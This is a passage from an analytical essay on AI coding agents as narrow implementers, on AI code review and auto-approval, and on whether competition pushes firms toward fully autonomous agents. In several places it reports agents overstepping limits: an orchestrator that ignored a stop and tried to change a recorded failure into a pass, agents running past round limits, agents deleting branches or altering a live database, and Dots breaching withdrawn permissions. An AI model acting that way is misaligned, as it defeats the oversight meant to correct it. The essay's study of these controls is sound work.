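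The program asks a language model a fixed series of questions. The model receives the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the files that probably need changing. It then sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and picks some to examine. Next it reads that code and chooses the places to edit. The program repeats that step to get four sets of locations, and requests ten patches for each set, 40 in total. The model also writes tests that should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. The program runs the tests, discards the patches that do worst, and submits the most common of the rest.

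Xia and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks, mostly bug fixes. The first four columns below are from their results, and the last divides the cost by the share of issues resolved.

| System | Model | Issues resolved | Cost per issue | Cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.20 |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 | $4.30 |
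| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.60 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.00 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 | $13.90 |

Agentless had the highest score of any open-source system. Moatless, an autonomous agent, was cheaper but solved fewer issues. The best commercial system scored 43%. OpenAI then used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

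Agentless restricts what the model does, but the model still has to work out the intent behind each issue from the text its author wrote. It often failed to do so. It produced tests that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' real fix. Xia and colleagues blame this partly on issues that contained too little information. A fixed pipeline can't get the missing information because it has no step for asking the person who wrote the issue.

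Fixed pipelines fell behind over the next two years. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists several descendants of Agentless, including SWE-Fixer, which reduced the process to two stages and scored 32.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (June 2026) reports 42.0% for Agentless with DeepSeek V3. It reports 70.0% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 for mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that leaves most decisions to the model. Because the models differ, the gap exaggerates how much the pipeline itself lowers scores. But a harness with almost no structure was enough for good results once the models had improved.

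One would expect this from Xia and colleagues' reasons for avoiding agents. They argued that agents got confused, followed misleading feedback and let one bad step spoil later ones, but those were largely weaknesses of 2024 models. They also argued that a person can follow three known stages more easily than dozens of turns the agent chose, and that reason has lasted better.

Researchers have kept the idea of fixed stages. *TDFlow* (2025) requires its model to follow a test-driven workflow, in which the tests come before the code. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) sends agents through Spec Kit's phases in order and automatically checks their work against the existing code as they go. Models act as both the developer and the product manager in that system, which solved 58.2% of SWE-bench Lite.

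### A model that plans and a model that codes

In September 2024 Aider, an open-source coding tool, added a mode that splits each task between two models. Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) explains that an "architect" describes how to solve the problem, in whatever form comes naturally, and an "editor" turns that description into exact changes to the files. OpenAI's o1 models prompted the idea, because they reasoned well but often formatted their edits incorrectly. The editor is about as narrow as an implementer can be, since it doesn't have to interpret the user's request or work out a solution. It can also be a much cheaper model.

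On Aider's benchmark, o1-preview scored 79.7% alone and 85.0% with DeepSeek as its editor. DeepSeek reached 85.0% by rewriting every file in full, which is slow. When it wrote only the changes, as o1-preview had done alone, the pair scored 80.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from the change of format. The smaller o1-mini gained more from the split, going from 61.1% to 69.2% without a change of format. So splitting the work helped mainly where the planning model was bad at writing the edits.

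Cognition adopted a similar split for Devin in June 2026, mostly to save money. In Devin Fusion, a frontier model (one of the most capable available) works alongside a cheaper "sidekick" that explores the code, makes broad edits and writes tests. *Devin Fusion review* (Adi, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the frontier model should delegate by default but keep "the plan, the interpretation of ambiguity, the final review". Each model has its own record of the session, since sending everything to both would cost too much. AI Engineer reports that the frontier model sees only selected information about the sidekick's work, because reading all of it could erase the savings. The frontier model therefore judges the consequences of a change partly from that selection.

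Cognition tested Fusion on FrontierCode, its own benchmark of whether a patch is good enough to merge. Fusion scored 47.9 at an average of $2.38 per task, compared with 44.8 at $3.64 for GPT-5.5 and 48.8 at $3.24 for Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition advertises a 35% saving, which matches the comparison with GPT-5.5, but the saving against Opus 4.8 is 27%. The saving has since grown. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that Fusion scored 63.2 at $1.43, compared with 63.6 at $2.68 for Claude Fable 5.1 alone.

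Cognition's published examples show where the split works. According to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), Fusion cut the cost of updating some old JavaScript by 62% with no loss of quality. Removing an outdated library from many files cost 32% less. But Cognition concludes that "when the judgment is the deliverable, delegating it backfires." On a complicated interface feature, the frontier model delegated decisions that needed judgement, and Adi reports that the quality score fell from 54 to 27.

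These results come from a company testing its own product on its own benchmark, but they make commercial sense. A buyer saves money when a cheap model does the routine coding, but gets bad software when that model also makes the hard decisions. On this reasoning, the hard decisions go to the most capable model available rather than to a person, whose time costs far more than $1.43.

### One ticket in Abnormal's pipeline

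In October 2026, the security company Abnormal published an unusually detailed account of such a system, its Nora Software Factory, which turns customers' bug reports into pull requests. The account follows one ticket from September, about a customer whose security dashboard showed nothing whenever they searched it.

A support engineer filed the bug at 08:48, and research agents started automatically. Nora's research stage reads the ticket, related tickets, transcripts of customer calls, internal documentation and a copy of the company's code. By 09:02 Nora had posted a comment that the bug needed a code change, with three possible fixes. It recommended the smallest, which was to make an existing piece of code pass along three search settings instead of one.

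At 12:29 Nora attached a plan that listed the two files to change, the test command, the team that should review the work, and what the change would leave alone. A coding agent carried out the plan in under eight minutes and added seven tests, all of which passed. The on-call engineer marked the pull request ready at 12:38 and approved it at 12:40. A second engineer approved it at 13:34, and it was merged a minute later. After the regular deployment, the on-call engineer closed the ticket at 16:06.

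The coding agent was a narrow implementer. It received a plan that settled what to change and where to stop. Its authority was also narrow, since it worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer) with no passwords for the live service and could produce only a draft. But the support engineer supplied only a complaint, and agents worked out what the customer had been trying to do, which of three fixes was best and what else the fix might affect.

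It is unclear how much a person contributed before the code existed. Abnormal writes that a person only decided whether to merge, but also that a person approves every plan before coding starts. If somebody approved this plan after it appeared at 12:29, they had only a minute or two to read it.

People supply some of the intent in advance. Nearly 40 employees have written 88 short files that record where important code is, whom to ask and which product decisions their teams have already made. The agents read these files, so a decision written down once can guide many later tickets. Abnormal learned that it needed these files from a one-week pilot. Nora opened 19 pull requests, and none fixed its ticket at the first attempt. One reason was that product decisions existed only in people's heads. At least 6 of the pilot's 16 tickets needed no code.

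By October Nora had researched more than 18,000 tickets and merged more than 360 pull requests. The ratio of the two is not a success rate, because only some teams let Nora write code and many tickets need only an explanation. Abnormal also counts how many of about 1,168 tickets got a second pull request. If those are all the tickets that got at least one, roughly three in ten led to a merge. That figure still understates the quality of the code, because people had read almost none of the pull requests that Abnormal closed without merging.

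The merge rates for individual projects are more informative. The four strongest projects, all from internal engineering teams, merged 61–82% of their pull requests. The project for customer issues merged 18.6%, and Abnormal explains that most of those tickets needed a product manager to refine the requirements first. The same pipeline did much worse when a person still had to decide what the customer should get than when the requirements were clear. The projects surely differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the benchmarks in which agents struggled with incomplete requests.

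Narrow plans also kept the changes small. Merged pull requests from Nora had a median of 94 changed lines, compared with 129 for ordinary human ones in September and 263 for those where an engineer directed the agent from the command line. Cognition's benchmark penalizes edits outside the task, even useful ones. Cognition found that when Fable 5.1 spent longer thinking, it solved more tasks but also made more unrequested changes, so its overall score fell.

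### When a model judges the consequences

Small changes and low prices are good reasons for companies to keep using narrow implementers. Shao reports that even Cognition, which advertises Bots that look after whole areas of a product, has those Bots use cheaper models for routine code. Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan told Anthropic that success in practice means turning a well-scoped ticket into a merged pull request. But an AI system can own the whole task and still use a narrow model for the coding, because other models can do the rest.

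| Design | Where the intent comes from | What the coding model works from | Who mainly works out the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit, Kiro | A short description that a model expands | A specification, plan and task | A model, with a person checking |
| Atlassian's tickets | Engineers and a planner agent | A detailed ticket | Engineers and a planner agent |
| Agentless | The issue as written | The issue and selected code | The same model, helped by tests |
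| Aider's architect mode | The user's request | The architect's solution | The architect model |
| Devin Fusion | The user's request | Jobs from the frontier model | The frontier model |
| Nora | The ticket, company records and teams' notes | A plan | Research and planning agents |

This move weakens the safety case's premise about training more than its other two. Training that rewards only the next step might suit a model that writes requested edits, but the planner is now the main concern. It is usually the most capable model in the system, has the most information about the users, and directs the others. Rewarding it for the coding model's results would risk the same problem as in the loan experiment, and using a less capable coding model would not reduce that risk.

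The limit on mistakes is much less affected when a model writes the plan, because a file list, a sandbox or a 94-line patch restrains the coding model in the same way as when a person writes it. Such limits are most dependable when ordinary software enforces them. Abnormal's coding agent can't use passwords for the live service because it has none, whereas Abdo and Brom's orchestrator was told to stop but usually carried on. Abdo and Brom also cite a study in which agents whose prompts set a limit of 30 rounds ran for as many as 67. However, these limits catch departures from the plan, not mistakes in it. If Nora had misunderstood why the dashboard was empty, its coding agent would have made the wrong change while staying within its limits.

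A plan lets people exercise judgement before the code is written, but only if someone reviews it. If an agent planned to send reminders at nine o'clock headquarters time, the product owner could spot the error in the plan in seconds, but would probably miss it in a dozen lines of code. An agent that goes directly from ticket to patch gives the product owner no plan to check. But a plan shows only the consequences that the planner thought of. If the plan for the OpenRefine fix didn't mention CSV files, a reviewer would have to know about the shared importer to see the danger.

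The implementer works most closely with the code, so it may catch problems the planner missed, but its reports help only if somebody acts on them. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, executors noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied each note into its log, but nobody acted on the notes until Abdo and Brom noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

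A company could give people back more of their role by having the planner send ambiguous questions to a person instead of settling them. It would keep the cheap coding model and the small patches but lose some speed. The delay would be slight for tickets like the empty dashboard, where the fix was apparent from the code, but much greater for Abnormal's customer issues, most of which needed a product manager before anyone could say what to build.

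## Who reviews and approves the agent's changes

The engineer at Abnormal approved the empty-dashboard fix in two minutes, which may have been long enough for such a small change. Keeping AI a narrow implementer depends on people making such judgements, but agents now produce far more changes than people can read closely. Since September 2026, companies have also sold AI that approves some of those changes itself.

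### More code than people can read

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two colleagues at Anthropic report that the number of changes entering the company's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At that rate, Wang thinks it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to review changes line by line.

Meta has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that each developer submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, and that the typical change by a person contained about twice as many significant lines. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had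 thousands waiting for review.

Surveys suggest that AI-generated code is also harder to review. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, written by a product executive at the software company Gearset, cites two from 2026. Developers told Sonar that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code, and 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. In GitLab's survey, 84% of developers and technology buyers said the biggest challenge with AI-generated code was governing what happens to it afterwards. Sonar and GitLab both sell tools for checking code, so they benefit from these answers, but Wu and colleagues' academic survey also found that most developers struggled to review agents' work.

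There is less evidence on how carefully people read the changes. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said customers reported that many of their pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, only 16% of Anthropic's own pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced AI reviewers, and 54% did afterwards. Some of the changes approved without such comments must have had nothing wrong with them, but probably not all. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that developers trust generated code too much, skip critical review, and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers don't check AI's code because it takes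 too long, though it doesn't name the survey.

Automated review therefore often replaces a hurried skim, not the careful reading that the narrow design assumes.

### Three agents with different powers

On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that approvals from Copilot, its AI reviewer, could count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

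Anthropic followed on 23 November with a more complete system. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents that take over most of the work after a developer opens a pull request.

Code Review looks for faults by comparing the change with the rest of the codebase from several angles. It tries to refute each problem it finds and posts the ones it cannot refute.

PR Steward works on failed tests, conflicts with other people's changes, and comments from human and AI reviewers. After each repair, it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything.

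Claude Approvals decides whether the change needs human review. The team writes an approval policy, which can be in ordinary language, and stores it in a file with the code. If the policy permits, Claude can approve a routine change without anyone looking at it. Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode before making Claude's approval a condition of merging.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) gives an example of how these fit together at Anthropic. A customer had misunderstood a page of documentation, which implied that an administrator's key could retrieve certain usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, whether anyone was already working on a fix, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with one. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals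 passed the change, and it was merged that evening. People spotted the problem and checked the wording, but the agent chose to write the fix when the product manager had only asked whether one was under way.

Developers can also start the process themselves with a command called /ship. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that the command submits the developer's work, reviews it, fixes the faults it considers real, and then watches the pull request for up to seven days. It will not submit changes to files that set rules for Claude or for reviews, so a developer has to submit those changes by hand. This restriction is sensible because an agent that could rewrite the rules for reviewing its work could weaken them. By default, /ship also ignores comments from strangers, who might use them to steer the agent.

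Separating repair from approval helps prevent the kind of failure Abdo and Brom saw, in which an orchestrator recorded a stop and then tried to change it to a pass. The separation helps less if the agents make the same mistakes.

### A policy with risk tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team was already merging some changes without human approval before Claude Ship went on sale. Claude writes about 90% of the team's own code. Wang says the team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts (merged changes the team has to undo) or incidents. An AI classifier reads each change and assigns it a risk level. The table follows @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's post. A flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release.

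| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can call for human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. At every risk level, the change has to pass its tests, and somebody has to fix each problem the AI reviewers raise or give a reason for dismissing it.

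Under this policy, moving everyone's calendar reminders to nine o'clock would probably count as an ordinary product change and need one approval. Adding an off switch for reminders, behind a flag, could go through without any. The product owner had to choose between these two options at the start, based on what users wanted. The risk levels mostly reflect how much a mistake could break and how easily the team could undo it. That is a reasonable way to ration engineers' time, but it would let through a harmless-looking feature that nobody wants.

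The classifier also has to predict what a change could do in order to decide that it needs no human review, and the narrow design reserves that job for people. Anthropic has delegated a similar decision for whole projects. Once it was confident in Claude's risk assessments, it let teams approve their own projects in its security review if Claude rated the launch as low-risk. If the model underestimates a risk, a person who might have noticed it isn't asked to review the work.

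The policy is moving towards having fewer people review and approve changes. In October, as @IT notes, the Code Review product that Anthropic sold only reported problems and left approval to people, while Anthropic's own team also used automated approval. By the end of November, customers could buy automated approval too.

### What the revert figures can show

According to Wang, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled between June and September, and the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. That share would probably have risen if AI reviewers had been approving many obviously broken changes.

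The figures still can't show how good the AI reviewers are, because besides Claude's review, changes went through tests, a security check and, in most cases, a trial among Anthropic's employees before a gradual release. A better coding model or a larger proportion of easy changes would also have lowered the revert rate. No comparison group went through the same process without Claude's review.

The number of reverted changes can also rise while the share reverted falls. If merges had doubled and the share reverted had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many changes as before. Merges rose somewhat more than that and the share fell somewhat more, so the actual number could have risen or fallen.

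A change that nobody reverts may still do harm. The team often repairs a bad change with another change or switches off its flag, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. For example, reminders sent at nine o'clock headquarters time would keep going out at that time until enough travellers complained. The team also watches incidents, which helps, but it published an improvement only for reverts.

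People still operate the service. The author of a change and an engineer on a weekly rota watch for trouble and can reverse a release quickly. However, the team has no automatic way to tighten the approval rules when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes through without human approval.

Meta has experience with many more changes through a system called RADAR, which first excludes sensitive areas such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. The language model approves the change only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and it has found no sign of risk. Approved changes typically delete unused code or add tests. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted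 a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

The second ratio is large, and selection could explain much of it, because RADAR handles changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times the average rate, and the rest at 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 times. The unflagged changes are therefore about 14 times less likely to cause incidents than the flagged ones, even before review. RADAR generally selects more strictly than this, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

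They also mention in a footnote that experts went through the incidents one by one. The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, this is better evidence for RADAR than the ratio, because it compares the two kinds of reviewer on the same changes.

RADAR has its loosest limits for narrow implementers. Many of the changes it handles come from an AI tool that follows a "runbook", a fixed set of instructions for one type of change, such as simplifying overcomplicated code. Changes from a runbook can merge without human review if they score among the safest 50%, compared with a default of the safest 5% for changes by human engineers. This applies only if the runbook has caused no incidents for 60 days, and a daily cap limits how many of its changes can merge.

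So people at Meta judge a type of change once, in advance, and the AI then repeats it thousands of times. This is a success for the narrow design and answers the complaint that people can't keep up, but it works because the tidy-ups are so similar. RADAR's AI reviewer is supposed to send back any change to business logic that needs human judgement, which would include most of the tickets that coding-agent companies advertise. Meta has also moved the boundary, raising one of RADAR's main limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. It reports no loss of safety, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

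### Tireless reviewers

The best argument for AI review is that every pull request gets the same checks, even the last one on a Friday, when a human reviewer may be bored. People can then concentrate on the changes most likely to cause harm.

AI reviewers also find real faults. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested models on code with known security weaknesses. Models detected and repaired about 50% of them in October 2024 and 75–80% in September 2025. Today's models are much stronger. The test was easier than real review in one respect, because every file contained a weakness.

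A company can also test an AI reviewer repeatedly on past mistakes, which few would try with their staff. The Claude Code team has collected pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and runs its reviewer on them every day. When engineers change the reviewer's instructions or model, they can see whether it catches more of these mistakes.

Tireless review can also go on too long, however. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. Engineers found that about 59% of the lines the reviewer kept objecting to had been there since the first round, so its first review had missed many bugs that it then reported a few at a time. The team changed the rules for repeat reviews, and the share of pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. That saves time, but it doesn't show that the code got better, because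 the pass rate would also rise if the reviewer just raised fewer objections.

### Blind spots that writer and reviewer share

In Anthropic's account, Claude wrote most of the code, and all the AI reviewers are also Claude. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a certain bug. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵) if their mistakes are independent, but could miss it one time in five if they share the same blind spot. Anthropic's agents vote on each finding, which can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that no agent noticed.

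In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) had a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such reviews over five weeks, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude, when asked to check, agreed was real. One of these bugs would have counted a customer's refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

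These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which supplied 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. Another review by Claude might also have found more bugs, as it did for 50 rounds at Anthropic. Showing that a different model helps would require comparing it with a second attempt by the same model. Another of paddo's tests comes closer to that, though it involved writing code rather than reviewing it. On one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

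Different models can share weaknesses too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used 600 programming tasks chosen because earlier models had made mistakes on them. Claude played no part in the selection, yet it made the same type of mistake on 62.8% of the tasks. Its code contained a security weakness in 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for code written by people. The human error rate suggests that some of the tasks were easy to get wrong. A model may also recognise in review a mistake it would make when writing, as Claude did when it confirmed the other models' findings. So a second model is probably worth having, but it isn't fully independent of the first.

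A harder problem is that a reviewer can miss a misread ticket even if it runs on an unrelated model from another company. According to @IT, Anthropic's reviewer compares a change with the intention stated in the pull request, and checks that it fits the system and breaks nothing else. But an agent that misread the ticket will usually describe its misreading as the intention, so the code and the description will match. The remedy is to give the reviewer the original complaint, and ideally someone to ask.

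TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports on a study in which 20.1% of AI-written patches fixed the weakness but changed how the application behaved, and only 26% fixed it without side effects. A reviewer checking only whether the weakness is gone would approve both groups. The researchers concluded that a patch with no human review does more harm than good on average, though results improved greatly when the AI had more context.

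Anthropic's training material *ai in the pr review loop* rightly shifts human attention to whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the job may shrink to reading another model's verdict. Johnson, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, quotes an expert named Jarrett, who wants automated reviews to come from a different tool than the one that wrote the code and expects that nine times out of ten, the human check might just be "did the cross check look good?"

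To overrule that verdict, a person has to understand the software. Google valued review mainly because it kept the code understandable to the people who work on it. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental picture of the codebase, and that the team doesn't think anyone needs one. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude to explain it. The explanation comes quickly and reflects the current code, but an engineer who relies on it is judging Claude's work partly by Claude's own description of it.

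### Actions that no reviewer sees

Requiring approval for pull requests protects only the main code, and an agent can do damage before it opens one. Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models that took initiative their users hadn't intended.

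Claude Code used to ask the user before it took certain actions. People get tired of being interrupted, so Anthropic has made a classifier the default on most plans, and a model now makes most of these small approvals as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval.

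The problem is harder for agents that work for weeks, such as OpenAI's Dots, because their permissions can change during the work. A team might let an agent test a database change on Monday and withdraw that permission on Wednesday. OpenAI tested whether Dots stayed within their authority in such cases. It found some violations of moderate severity, but no severe ones and no theft of data, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Users must give explicit consent before a Dot changes a password or permanently deletes data.

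It is reassuring that the test found no severe violations, but the company was testing its own product, and the test was shorter than the months a Dot might spend on a job. The moderate violations matter for the narrow design because they show that telling an agent the limits of its authority doesn't reliably keep it within them. Withholding access altogether, as Abnormal does with its live service, is safer than relying on a classifier to recognise every dangerous command in time.

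## Whether competition defeats the narrow design

Withholding access makes an agent safer, but a person then has to do whatever the agent can't. A company that keeps its agents narrow pays for this in engineers' time, and a competitor whose agents own whole tasks may not. Some people therefore think the narrow design can't last, however safe it is. The argument has five premises:

1. Companies buy coding agents to save human time on each finished change.
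2. Narrow designs spend that time on writing specifications and reviewing the results.
3. Saving it requires the AI to recover intent and reason about consequences.
4. Part of the harm from bad changes falls on outsiders, so prices leave it out.
5. No seller can hold back alone, because its customers would go to one that doesn't.

If all five are true, narrow products will lose market share. Narrowness could still work as a safety design, because a safety measure can be effective even if few people buy the product that uses it.

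### Gwern's case for agents

The core of the argument comes from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written years before today's coding agents. Gwern claims that agents are more useful than tools and also become more intelligent.

The first claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps still take as long as before. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a stock trade, even an instant algorithm can only double the speed. Suppose a software change takes an hour to specify, three hours to code and an hour to review. An AI that codes instantly cuts the total from five hours to two. To go any faster, a company has to cut the specification or the review.

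Gwern adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess games have clear results, so players could see when they had stopped helping. A software company has no such test for many of its decisions. It may never learn whether an off switch for reminders would have been better than a new sending time, so it could easily remove people from such decisions too early or keep them involved too long.

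The second claim is that an agent can learn more from the same effort, because it can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each one. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do everything a tool does and sometimes more.

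This second claim is a strong objection to a tool that can't act at all, but a much weaker one to a narrow implementer. Most of Gwern's examples are choices about computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how to design a neural network. A narrow implementer can make these choices too, since it selects which files to open, runs tests and tries again. It doesn't choose what the software should do, and nothing in the examples suggests that choosing when to send reminders would make it a better programmer. The proof also assumes that an agent will do nothing when that is the best option, but half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested.

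The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. Barak argued that training a very large model to predict fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. Such models would provide most of the intelligence, and whatever makes a system an agent could be a small addition. Barak's example was GPT-3.5, for which almost all of the computation went into learning to predict text and very little into making it a useful chatbot. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, so the share of computation used for prediction has probably fallen.

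Barak's reply weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but largely accepts the claim about usefulness. Barak expects companies to build agents, doesn't think tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, and doesn't argue that people must always stay involved. If a predictor needs only a small addition to become an agent, a company can also make that addition easily. The reply gives more support to the safety case, because if most of a model's understanding of people comes from predicting text, a developer may be able to build an agent that infers intent well without training it on distant outcomes.

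### When ownership is cheaper

A simple cost model shows when a company would let an AI own a task. All its figures are illustrative. Let *w* be an engineer's hourly wage and *h* the hours that ownership saves on one change. Let *p* be the added probability of failure when nobody writes a specification or reviews the result as closely, and *L* the loss if the change fails. Ownership is cheaper when

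*w* × *h* > *p* × *L*

Suppose letting the AI own a task saves one hour of work at $100 and adds one percentage point to the chance of failure. The company breaks even when *L*, the cost of a failure, is $100 / 0.01 = $10,000. If a failure would cost less than that, the company saves money by letting the AI own the task. Badly timed reminders might cost the calendar company a few hundred dollars in cancelled subscriptions, so it would have little reason to pay for a careful specification.

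Suppose outsiders bear half of any loss. The company counts only its own half, so it accepts ownership when a failure would cost up to $20,000 in total. If a failure would cost $15,000, ownership saves the company $100 but adds $75 to its expected losses and $75 to those of outsiders. Together they are $50 worse off, but the company is $25 better off and chooses ownership.

| Case | Hours saved | Added chance of failure | Company's share of the loss | Break-even total loss |
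|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears everything | 1 | 1 point | 100% | $10,000 |
| Outsiders bear half | 1 | 1 point | 50% | $20,000 |
| Outsiders bear half, specifications are cheaper | 0.25 | 1 point | 50% | $5,000 |
| Outsiders recover 40% of their losses from the company | 1 | 1 point | 70% | about $14,300 |
| Outsiders bear half, the agent is better | 1 | 0.1 point | 50% | $200,000 |

Reducing the time spent on specifications favours the narrow design. If a model drafts the specification and reviewing is also faster, the narrow design might need only 15 more minutes of a person's time than ownership. Ownership then saves $25 per change, and the company should keep the narrow design wherever the possible loss exceeds $5,000. This reasoning holds only if the person reads the draft properly.

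Legal liability also favours the narrow design, because it makes the company pay for some of the outsiders' losses. If outsiders could recover all their losses, the break-even loss would go back to $10,000.

Better agents have the opposite effect. They could even make failure less likely under ownership than under the narrow design, if they investigate the code and catch mistakes that a hurried person would have put in the specification, as might have happened with OpenRefine. Ownership would then be cheaper no matter how large the loss from a failure.

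Few companies could tell whether an agent had become that good at avoiding rare but expensive failures. If a mistake in a payment system could cost $1 million, saving an hour is worthwhile only if letting the agent own the task adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of failure. A team would need about 30,000 changes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low. Meta has merged more than 330,000 changes through RADAR, so it could try to measure this for the simple changes RADAR handles. Most companies will never have enough data, so they would have to guess or trust the seller.

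### Buyers who want control

Buyers pay to save time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a trial by the journalist Casey Newton, who estimated that a Dot did about two hours of work in return for 15 minutes of effort. At $100 an hour, the hour and three-quarters saved is worth $175. But the work was drafting emails, filling in an insurance document and turning down a radio interview, all of which Newton could check at a glance. Code often takes much longer to check, which can cancel the saving.

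Buyers also pay for control. According to Business Standard, OpenAI lets users set rules for what a Dot may do and when it must ask permission. A seller that removed those rules to save users a few clicks might well lose business. But the rules limit only a Dot's authority, and it remains free to interpret the user's goal. Competition therefore seems more likely to preserve narrow authority than narrow input. Gwern's own example of stock trading fits this pattern. Programs trade too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but firms tightly restrict what the programs can do.

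The premise that narrow designs use up people's time is true of most tickets but false for repetitive work. At Meta, one runbook can direct thousands of similar changes. If a runbook took 40 hours to write at $100 an hour and covered 2,000 changes, it would cost $2 per change, so an agent that owned the whole task would save little by skipping it. The premise holds best for customers' bug reports and new features, where each request needs its own decisions.

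An AI can also save time without working out everything by itself. SWE-RPG found that agents given incomplete requests often fail because they miss requirements, but an agent can ask about them. A question that takes an engineer five minutes to answer costs about $8. If the answer lowers the chance of a $10,000 failure by 0.1 percentage points, it saves $10 on average, so the question is worth asking. Competition should therefore favour agents that ask a few good questions over agents that never ask. An agent that asks would still own the task in most respects, since it would decide which questions were worth a person's time.

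AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly that people and organisations will remain in control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of people's work. It also predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt technologies much more slowly than researchers invent them. Coding agents have spread faster than that, yet even Google DeepMind's developers still hand few pull requests entirely to an agent. Companies can evidently adopt agents quickly without giving up control at the same pace, which leaves more time to change the rules than the competition argument suggests.

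### Losses that fall on outsiders

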